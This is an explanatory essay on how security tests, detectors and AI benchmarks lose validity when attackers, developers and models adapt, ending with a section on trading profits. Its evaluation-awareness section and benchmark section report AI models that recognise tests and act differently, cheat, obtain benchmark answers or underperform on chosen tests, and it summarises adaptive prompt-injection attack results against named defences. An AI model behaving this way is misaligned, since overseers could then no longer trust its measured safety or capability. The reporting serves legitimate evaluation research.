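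The results for individual defences are more convincing. The best static attack beat the undefended agent in 46.2% of cases, so keeping only the cases where it worked would roughly double its success rate. If PIGuard's rate doubled too, it would be about 11%, far below the 50% in the adaptive column. That column also compares all the defences on the same 40 cases. The best attack on PIGuard succeeded in 20 of them and the best attack on Sandwiching in 11, even though the static test favoured PIGuard.

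*AutoDojo* (2026) found the same weakness on a different model, GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. Five of the ten defences tested on this model kept the success rate of static attacks close to zero. Only Progent, which checks each of the agent's proposed actions against a fixed policy, still did so when the attacks adapted.

A defence can also lower the attack rate by making the agent less useful. Under static attack, agents completed the user's task 25.5% of the time with PromptGuard and 44.5% of the time with no defence. Evaluations therefore need to report a score for ordinary work beside the security score.

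### Detectors and the calendar

Malware detectors face opponents who constantly release new software. Researchers can capture some of this adaptation without recruiting attackers, by training a detector on older examples and testing it on newer ones.

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) trained and tested two well-known malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. When they mixed the years at random, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When they trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016, the detectors scored 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of close variants, and random mixing puts members of the same family in both the training and the test data. A detector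 in real use has to deal with families that did not exist when it was trained.

To summarise performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time. If *f*ₖ is the score in test period *k* and there are *N* periods,

AUT = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σ (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁)/2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1

Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a deep-learning detector 0.64. MaMaDroid had the highest originally reported F1 of the three, up to 0.99. The test behind that score mixed the years and contained 86% malware, though only around 10% of Android apps are malware. A higher share of malware raises F1 even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of good apps. Its F1 is 0.77 if 10% of apps are malware, because a third of its alarms are false, and 0.94 if 90% are malware, because fewer than 1% of its alarms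 are false.

*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware-detection contest that uses AUT to choose a winner. AUT is a better basis for this than a score from a single test period, but it doesn't show the trend. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in successive quarters has an AUT of 0.6. A detector that scores 0.6 every quarter has the same AUT, although its final score is twice as high.

Later studies have confirmed the decline. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used apps up to 2018. DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.85 when years were mixed to 0.47 when apps were kept in time order, and a deep-learning detector's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. Deep learning no longer had the advantage it showed in the earlier study.

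*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to 2025 with 858,859 apps. Six detectors that used features of the app's files had F1 scores of about 0.9 on apps from close to the training period, about 0.4 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.28 to 0.36 on later ones. Their ability to rank apps by risk declined less. The chance that one of them, LightGBM, rated a random malicious app as riskier than a random harmless one fell only from 98% to 84%. Part of the fall in F1 may therefore come from an outdated cutoff for labelling apps as malware, which is easier to fix than a detector that can't recognise new malware.

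Time-ordered tests don't separate attackers' responses from other drift, because Android itself and honest apps also changed over these years. A steep decline isn't inevitable, either. *Moirae* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs each app and watches what it does. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector fell from 92% to 62%. This may be because malware can change its code more easily than it can avoid doing harm. But the agent's language model may have learned about these malware families from text written after 2021, and it wouldn't have that advantage against next year's malware.

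Detectors of deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, can lose accuracy faster. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random fake gets a higher suspicion score than a random real video, so guessing gives 50%. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), a detector's AUROC fell from 99.7% on one version of a dataset to 90.2% on the next, which contained newer fakes. *DF26* (2026) tested two leading detectors that had scored 94.3% and 92.3% on an older benchmark. On fakes from newer generators, they scored 49.8% and 63.1%.

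*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports results for seven detectors at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of real videos. The detectors caught on average only 2.8% to 6.4% of the fakes from each closed-source generator, about as many as flagging 5% of videos at random would catch.

Most companies that build video generators aim to make realistic videos, not to beat detectors, so this decline is closer to drift than to an attacker's response. A forger who tested each video against a particular detector before posting it could presumably evade that detector more often.

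### Why hacking benchmarks saturate

In tests of hacking ability, the AI is the attacker, and the tests' usual weakness is that the target never reacts. Many of these tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string of text. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which success rates on such puzzles rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. A founder of the security company Armadin considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

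Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the attacker has to complete a long chain of steps, are harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of its ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. By August 2026 two newer models could nearly finish the 32-step range called "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them shows only that a model can take over an unmonitored network.

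Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added AI defenders that strengthened the machines and responded to intrusions while an AI attacker worked. With the best defensive strategy, the share of flags the attacker captured fell from 100% to 0% on networks of six and 30 machines. On a larger business network, the attacker took control of 45% fewer machines and progressed at a third of the speed. But when a smaller model defended that business network, the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

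A score on a defended range therefore depends on the defender, just as a rating depends on the pool of opponents. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in this business, expect defended ranges to stay difficult because better models will improve both sides. That would require both sides to improve equally, which they did not test. If they did, the attackers' success rate would stay flat while their ability grew. A tester has to keep the defender fixed to track ability, and use the defenders that real networks use to estimate the current risk.

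### A flaw that lost its value

Attackers' advantages fade too. An attacker who alone knows about a software flaw can exploit it on every machine that has it, until the developers find out and release a patch. This happened to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. Researchers had found them in 2024, but they went unfixed because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to use them to take over servers. The fixes came out publicly on 21 October, after a months-long effort to get them to the largest web hosts first.

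*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attack attempts had begun by 17 October. The security company CrowdSec counted 612 new internet addresses trying to exploit the flaws on the day after the release, then about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday. This decline is not clear evidence that patching worked, because CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) attributes the lack of mass attacks to the absence of any public attack code that worked reliably on a standard installation. Half of the addresses sent only one request, so the count is more a measure of curiosity about the flaws than of the danger they posed.

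The patch itself has a clearer effect, because no attacker, however skilled, can exploit the flaw on a server with a complete fix. If 80% of servers install it, only a fifth as many remain exposed. PHP versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Even updated servers needed another update in November, when PHP completed one of the October fixes and repaired other critical flaws, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

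Publishing a security flaw, unlike publishing a trading signal, can lead attackers to exploit it more, at least for a while, because they may read the announcement before owners install the patch.

The 2024 judgement that nobody could exploit these bugs also went out of date, even though the bugs did not change. It may have been reasonable at the time, but attackers' tools have since improved.

### Measuring effort

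Instead of reporting a pass or a fail, a tester can report how success grows with the attacker's effort. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. A defence that stops 99% of attacks may be good enough if the attacker gets one try, but it is nearly useless if the attacker can try hundreds of times. An attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the formula implies, and one who loses an account after each failure will succeed less often.

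An attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once, here 100. If each attempt costs $2, a break-in costs about $200, which deters an attacker who would gain $150. If cheaper AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, a break-in costs about $100, and the defence no longer deters that attacker even though neither it nor *p* has changed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a pass-or-fail result can hide how long a defence lasts. An AI attacker revised its approach over many rounds to extract secrets from three models running with default safety settings. All three leaked everything and so would have failed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. If a test ends before the defence fails, the tester should report a result such as "more than 500 rounds" rather than leave it out of the average.

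A security test needs to report the attack method as well as the number of attempts. He et al. used six adaptive methods, whose success rates against PIGuard on Qwen3-4B ranged from 22.5% to 50.0%. A tester using only the weakest method would have missed more than half of the successes found by the strongest.

### Who runs the test, and for how long it counts

He and colleagues also built a defence, RETA. The best adaptive attack on it succeeded in only 3 of the 40 cases on Qwen3-4B, a better result than any other defence achieved. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the attack's success rate runs from about 2% to 20%. The developers also chose the attacks and the budgets, as the developers of the thirteen broken image defences had done. People who design a defence tend to look for the failures they had in mind when they built it. Outsiders who gain something by breaking it are more likely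 to find the others. They also need to repeat their tests, because new attack methods appear and each software update creates a new target.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol that outsiders could use. The attacker knows the defence's rules and can optimise against them. The tester records how many attacks succeed, how much ordinary work the agent still completes, and how often it asks the user for approval, since a user who has to approve everything may stop reading the requests.

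Each result should carry an expiry date, which the tester can estimate from how fast attackers are improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose a defence withstands attacks that would take a human expert up to ten hours, and likely attackers have AI that can manage one-hour tasks. At that rate, their AI will reach ten-hour tasks in about 16 months. AISI's November 2025 estimate, a doubling every eight months, would have given about 27 months. Since later models beat even the faster trend, a cautious tester would set the expiry date sooner than 16 months. A result should also expire at once after some events, such as a change to the defence or, for a deepfake detector, the release of a much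 better video generator.

### What a test can certify

As in Go and poker, a failed attack proves much less than a successful one. *RAISED* (2026) tested its defence against planted instructions with an adaptive attack program, which found nothing to build on in most set-ups. The paper concluded that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited its claims to static attacks. The same program had succeeded in 12.5% to 25% of cases against the seven defences that He and colleagues tested on Qwen3-4B.

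Failed attacks provide some evidence of security if the search was strong enough to break similar defences, but this evidence is hard to quantify. If *n* random trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one defence leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which would put the rate below 0.02%. But this calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can choose one that doesn't. The test can show only that attackers with a stated level of knowledge, access and budget had not succeeded by a stated date.

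That defence was a filter in ordinary program code that checks each reply before the user sees it. All the defences in the study that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Attackers can't persuade the filter to ignore its rule, so its protection may last longer than a model's. Developers can sometimes also prove a narrow property, for example that an agent has no way to send money without a person's approval. Such a proof remains valid as attackers improve, provided the software matches the proof's assumptions. But it covers only that property, and the person might still approve a fraudulent payment.

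Broader claims about how a model behaves still depend on testing, which can mislead if the model recognises the test and acts differently elsewhere.

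## What happens when developers and models adapt to the test?

Benchmark scores influence sales, investment and regulation, so developers have good reason to train towards them, which makes a benchmark a reflexive environment too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical studies for the European Commission's research centre, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A developer who wants to avoid regulation may therefore prefer a low score, and researchers have shown that models can underperform on chosen tests.

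Developers can adapt without cheating. If a test covers only mathematics and coding, a company can spend its whole budget on them. The score will be accurate for those two skills, but buyers who treat it as a measure of general ability will expect too much.

### Evaluation as a game

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models benchmarking as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants a model that does well across all the tasks people need, weighted by how often each comes up, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants the highest published score and may know tasks that the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then decides what to train, and the evaluator runs the test.

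Suppose that four skills matter equally, the evaluator can test only mathematics and coding, and a model's score on each skill is the square root of the share of training spent on it.

| | Training on mathematics and coding | Training on the other two skills | Benchmark score | Average over all four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator publishes its task list | 50% each | 0% | 71% | 35% |
| Developer expects any of the four skills | 25% each | 25% each | 50% | 50% |

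Publishing a benchmark's list of tasks raises the model's score but makes the model worse. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best model for society if it omits tasks that matter.

If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by training for every task that might be on the list, weighted by how likely it seems. Compared with the best possible model, society then loses at most

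4*B* × TV(*μ*, *π*)

Here *μ* is the true importance of each task and *π* is the developer's belief about what the test might contain. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two are, from 0 to 1. *B* is the largest possible difference in score between two models on any task. In the second row of the table, belief and importance match, so the loss is zero.

The evaluator in that row still can't test the other two skills. Secrecy works there because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. A developer who guessed correctly would train just as narrowly as if the evaluator had published the list.

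### Leaks and new tasks

Each round of testing gives the developer a better idea of the list. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks a round and *N* tasks exist in total, Truong and colleagues' limit on the loss after *t* rounds is proportional to

*kt*/(*kt* + *N*)

With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, this fraction is 17% after 10 rounds, 50% after 50 and 80% after 200. Revealing one task per round reduces it to 2%, 11% and 33%, but a score from one task is very noisy. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30 points for a single task and about 11 points for an average over eight.

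New questions of the same kinds prevent memorisation, but developers can still specialise in those kinds. To restore the incentive for broad training, the evaluator has to add kinds of task that earlier tests missed. It can find these through user complaints and reports of failures. If such tasks replace a share *ρ* of the test's weight each round, the original gap in coverage shrinks to (1 − *ρ*)ᵗ of its size after *t* rounds. With *ρ* at 10%, 35% of the gap is left after ten rounds. Some mismatch remains because the evaluator fills gaps imprecisely. Old leaks also lose their value, so with eight tasks a round the leaked fraction levels off at 17% instead of rising towards 100%.

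Truong and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of tasks to reveal. With the figures above, the result is about two per round, which would leave a standard error of 21 points, far too large to rank leading models. The formula weights variance and lost coverage equally, which is arbitrary. The more useful result is that an evaluator who updates faster can reveal more tasks.

To test the theory, they built a simulation from the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. A statistical model reduced the questions to eight underlying skills. The simulated evaluator knew only 90 questions from a pool of 400, those that relied on four of the skills. A simulated developer divided a fixed budget among all eight skills.

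The developer neglected the four hidden skills however many tasks the evaluator published. Under random testing, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result, while one who knew about fewer skills did worse. Over 200 rounds without new kinds of task, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more. When *ρ* was 10% or 20%, the loss peaked and then fell. The total loss varied by a factor of about 90 across settings and was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the test. Truong and colleagues say that many benchmarks work this way by default.

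The experiment used questions from a real benchmark but did not observe real companies adapting, so it tests the mathematics, not how developers behave. Fast updating may also be unrealistic, since HELM, a public collection of benchmarks run by Stanford, added only about 20 in five years.

### Public, private and refreshed tests

Evaluators can publish a test, keep it secret or keep changing it, and each choice has a cost.

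| | Trust | Comparability | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, fixed | Anyone can check the questions | Good until developers train towards the test | Low, because evaluators can reuse it |
| Private | Outsiders have to trust the evaluator | Good while the questions stay secret | Higher, because of security |
| Regularly refreshed | Depends on who chooses the new questions | Poor between dates, unless old models take the new test | Highest, because of new questions and retesting |

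A companion paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, recommends keeping a test's questions, answers and scoring rules private while publishing what the test should measure and the evidence that it does so. The owner of the SAT, an American college admissions test, already keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

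Test questions are harder to keep secret with AI, because an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The US standards institute NIST avoids this problem in face recognition by having vendors submit their software, which it tests on images the vendors never see. NIST is also easier to trust than a company because it is a government body with nothing to sell. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL but also supplies training data to AI developers, so its tests may resemble the data its clients bought.

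Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the results. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study that found only four of 24 leading language-model benchmarks provided scripts for reproducing their results.

### Choosing the best score on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, relies on its users for new test prompts. A user enters any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo-like ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only the version they preferred.

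Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena's operators replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the scores don't indicate a real difference (LMArena, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*). That is correct, but a developer who picks the higher score still gains from a difference due to chance. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high.

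LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. The two figures are compatible, because errors shrink as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide to the size of the gain. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena points out that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily.

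Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for training aimed at voters' tastes. Arena said Meta should have made clear that its listed Llama 4 model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users also repeat prompts, which gives developers with access to old ones an advantage. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

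To measure this advantage, researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at answering Arena's prompts but no better at MMLU. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain on the live site. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that correlation is among existing models and may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

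Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the study's researchers work for Cohere, which enters models on it.

Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply ignored the versions whose scores developers never publish. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several versions privately. Arena now marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but readers still can't tell how many versions a developer tried.

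Refreshing a benchmark also makes models harder to compare. Singh and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of four models on which the mix of tasks gradually changed. When they retired one model halfway through, the final ranking changed because that model's results came only from the old mix.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can also act differently during a test if it can tell the test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing gives 50%, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. A 2025 study by Needham and others had found up to 83% overall and 95% for agents. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so comparing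 them doesn't show how much models have improved.

Models may recognize a test less often when nobody asks them whether they are being tested. They may also recognize one without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent test prompts and real ones differently inside their networks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

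When a model can recognise tests, its safety score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it treats as real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 6%. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, and the model appears safer even though the rate in real use is still about 10%.

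Early evidence suggests that some models behave better when they know about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same change barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. These figures cover only one situation, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

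Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted results in opposite directions. An evaluator therefore can't correct a safety score by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

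Li and colleagues propose reporting how easily models can recognise a test alongside its safety results. Readers would then know when to be cautious, but not how far off the score is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported internal signs that test awareness shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, it said little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

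Comparing a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do routinely, measures the gap between them directly. But evaluators can do this only once people are using the model, and the real cases have to be as difficult as the tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, suggests removing details of specific evaluations from training data, but wants more experiments before formally recommending it. Choosing tasks at random makes it harder for developers to adapt to a test, but it doesn't stop models from adapting, because a model may recognise even an unfamiliar task as a test.

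### A narrower skill or a less valuable one

When a developer trains a model towards a benchmark, the model may gain a real skill that is narrower than its score suggests. The model trained on Arena data, for example, improved at answering Arena's prompts. A buyer can find the limits of such a skill by testing the model on other tasks, and the developer can often reduce those limits with broader training.

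When a market adapts, a model may be as skilled as before but earn less, for example because faster traders have already acted on news that it reads correctly. Testing the model on other tasks won't reveal that loss, and broader training won't restore the profit unless it helps the model find something that rivals have missed.

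## Does a lead in AI capability bring lasting profits in financial markets?

A trading firm with a better AI model than its rivals may find mispricings they have missed. One argument for why this lead should last is that rivals can't easily copy an unreleased model, private data or experienced staff, and the firm can spend its profits on more of each to stay ahead.

The opposing argument is that every signal earns less as others find it, and that rivals can soon buy or download a model nearly as good. Each strategy can also absorb only a limited amount of capital. In the earlier model of equal traders, a trader who alone knows of a 100-basis-point mispricing buys $50 million of the share and earns $250,000. A trader with $5 billion to invest would earn no more from it. The firm therefore can't keep compounding its profits in the same trade and has to spend them on finding new trades.

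### What rivals miss, and for how long

Suppose that nine rivals see only 80 of the 100 basis points and trade first, without allowing for a better-informed leader. They push the price up by 72 basis points. The leader, who sees all 100, then trades alone on the remaining 28 and earns $19,600. If the rivals see 95 of the 100, the leader earns about $5,300. The leader values the share perfectly in both cases, as did the sole trader who earned $250,000, so the profits differ because of how much the next-best traders miss.

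The length of the lead relative to the half-life of the edge also matters. Suppose a new signal at first earns its only user $250,000 a month, and this profit would fade even without rivals, perhaps because the data behind the signal become less useful. After six months, eight rivals match the leader, and its profit drops to 4% of what a sole user would be earning at that point, as in the earlier case with nine traders.

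| Half-life of the profit | Leader earns during the six-month lead | Leader earns afterwards | A permanent sole user would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $355,000 | $200 | $361,000 |
| 6 months | $1.08 million | $43,000 | $2.16 million |
| 2 years | $1.38 million | $291,000 | $8.66 million |

A leader with a six-month lead collects nearly all the profit a signal will ever earn if the signal's half-life is one month, but the total is small. A signal with a two-year half-life is worth 24 times as much, but the leader gets only 19% of it. In both cases, the lead produces lasting profits only if the leader keeps finding new signals before its rivals do.

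In these examples a small lead earns a small profit. Some trades work differently, because whoever arrives first takes everything.

### High-frequency trading

High-frequency traders use automated systems that react within tiny fractions of a second. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, outdated offers remain for a moment on others, and the first trader to reach them profits. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and it is the best-measured case of a technological lead in trading.

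Ordinary exchange records show who won each of these races but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade. The average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, and these accounted for 22% of trading volume. The winner was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate from this one exchange to estimate a total of around $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets.

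Three firms had about 55% of the race wins and 66% of the losses, and six firms had 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. Their large share of the wins therefore comes from entering so many races rather than from winning an unusually high proportion of them. Even if every firm had identical technology, somebody would win each race, because the exchange processes orders one at a time. An exchange that grouped orders into frequent auctions could remove this source of profit without making anyone's technology worse.

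Researchers need a longer record to find out whether the same firms stay ahead. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They measured each firm's reaction time as the delay between another trader accepting one of the firm's standing offers and the firm's next active order, using the fastest 0.1% of cases.

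In their regression, average daily revenue was about 10,900 kronor for firms outside the five fastest, 26,300 for those ranked second to fifth, and 51,000 for the fastest. Once the regression included a firm's rank, its speed in microseconds no longer made a significant difference. The fastest firms earned more because they captured more trades, and their revenue per krona traded wasn't clearly higher.

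These profits persisted despite competition. The fastest reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to 10 over the five years, yet the industry's total revenue rose slightly. Revenue stayed about as concentrated as if three or four equal firms had shared it. New firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. Despite the cost of the speed race, the public accounts of several large high-frequency firms show trading profits of 27% to 65% of revenue.

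The evidence that individual firms stayed ahead is good over months but weaker over years. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was, on average, 0.63 standard deviations above it in the next. The equivalent figure for Sharpe ratios was 0.76. From one day to the next, the revenue figure was only 0.24, which suggests that daily revenue depends mostly on luck, while monthly revenue reflects steadier differences between firms. The evidence over years is weaker because stable concentration across the industry doesn't prove that the same firms led throughout.

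Baron and colleagues also studied two occasions when the exchange offered faster connections. Firms that moved up the speed ranking improved their results more than firms that moved down. This makes it more likely that speed itself caused the higher revenue, though the comparison includes only seven firms.

So a lead can bring profits for years even when the closest rivals' technology improves too. But speed is an unusually favourable case for the leader, because the exchange's rules give the whole trade to whoever is a few microseconds ahead. A firm whose model values a company slightly more accurately than its rivals' models earns only from the difference in accuracy. The sums are also modest. The fastest firm's 51,000 kronor a day was about $6,500 at the exchange rate of late 2014, and the firm could not have earned much more by trading the same 25 stocks with more capital.

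### Concentrated profits on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Its public ledger records every trade, so researchers can add up each account's gains and losses.

Profits in prediction markets are extremely concentrated. In the June 2026 version of *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. About 70% of users lost money, so this group makes up only about 0.3% of all users. An earlier version put the share of profits at 84.1%, according to Edelstein (2026) in *Study*, but it used only 70 million trades, up to October 2025. The two samples are too different to show that profits are becoming less concentrated.

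Luck can produce a share this high when people bet very different amounts. Suppose 990 people each bet $10 on a fair coin flip and 10 people each bet $10,000, and half of each group wins. The five large winners are 1% of the 500 winners but take 91% of the gains. If everyone plays again, those five are no more likely to win than anyone else.

Edelstein argues that Polymarket's winners are skilled, because contracts bought by the top 2% of traders paid 8 to 15 cents more than they cost. But anyone with a large profit must have held contracts that paid more than they cost, whether through skill or through luck, like the five lucky people in the coin game. A more informative test is whether the same accounts win again. Akey and colleagues found that performance persisted only modestly from month to month, and say that this may reflect sample selection instead of skill. Selection could produce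 this persistence if, for example, unsuccessful traders quit and drop out of the later months.

The evidence of lasting skill is better for a small group of accounts. According to LeCompte's summary in *Wisdom of a Few?*, the April 2026 paper *Prediction Market Accuracy* classed 3.1% of 1.72 million accounts as skilled, and 44% of those still qualified on later data. That is far above 3.1%, but active accounts are probably easier to classify as skilled, which would exaggerate the difference. Skilled traders and market makers (who post prices at which others can trade) together earned just over 30% of profits, so most went to accounts that had not shown lasting skill.

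Automated trading appears to account for much of the concentration. In April 2026, Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, reported Bloomberg's analysis of every account active since the start of 2025. Using a definition from the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova, they counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made at least 1,000 trades in total. The bots gained $131 million as a group, and all the other accounts lost the same amount. Most of the bots lost money, and most of the gain went to 823 accounts that each made more than $100,000.

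None of this shows that AI skill caused the gains. The definition counts trades, so it can include busy humans and programs that follow a fixed rule. It may also cover many accounts, since Pew Research Center (2026) found that 11% of the 11,989 accounts it examined over about six weeks had already made 1,000 trades or more.

Della Vedova also found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the bots, but traded later and at worse prices. For example, a trader who pays 90 cents each for $1 contracts that pay out 85% of the time loses an average of 5 cents per contract, while one who pays 45 cents for contracts that pay out half the time gains an average of 5 cents, despite being wrong much more often.

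Some profits required no forecast. If one contract pays $1 when an event happens and costs 45 cents, and another pays $1 when it doesn't and costs 52 cents, anyone who buys both is certain to make 3 cents. DL News describes a study that put the total profit from such arbitrage trades at almost $40 million. Three accounts made $4.2 million of it in a year, from just over 10,200 bets. Simple software can spot these price gaps, and the fastest trader gets the profit.

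Capital also helps. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tended to post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accepted existing offers. Waiting ties up money on the exchange. Polymarket's winners may still earn steady profits for years, since the site doesn't limit or ban them as many bookmakers do, according to Chepkova (2026), in *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*. But those profits could continue without any lead in AI, as long as new customers keep accepting bad prices.

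### Funds that adopted AI early

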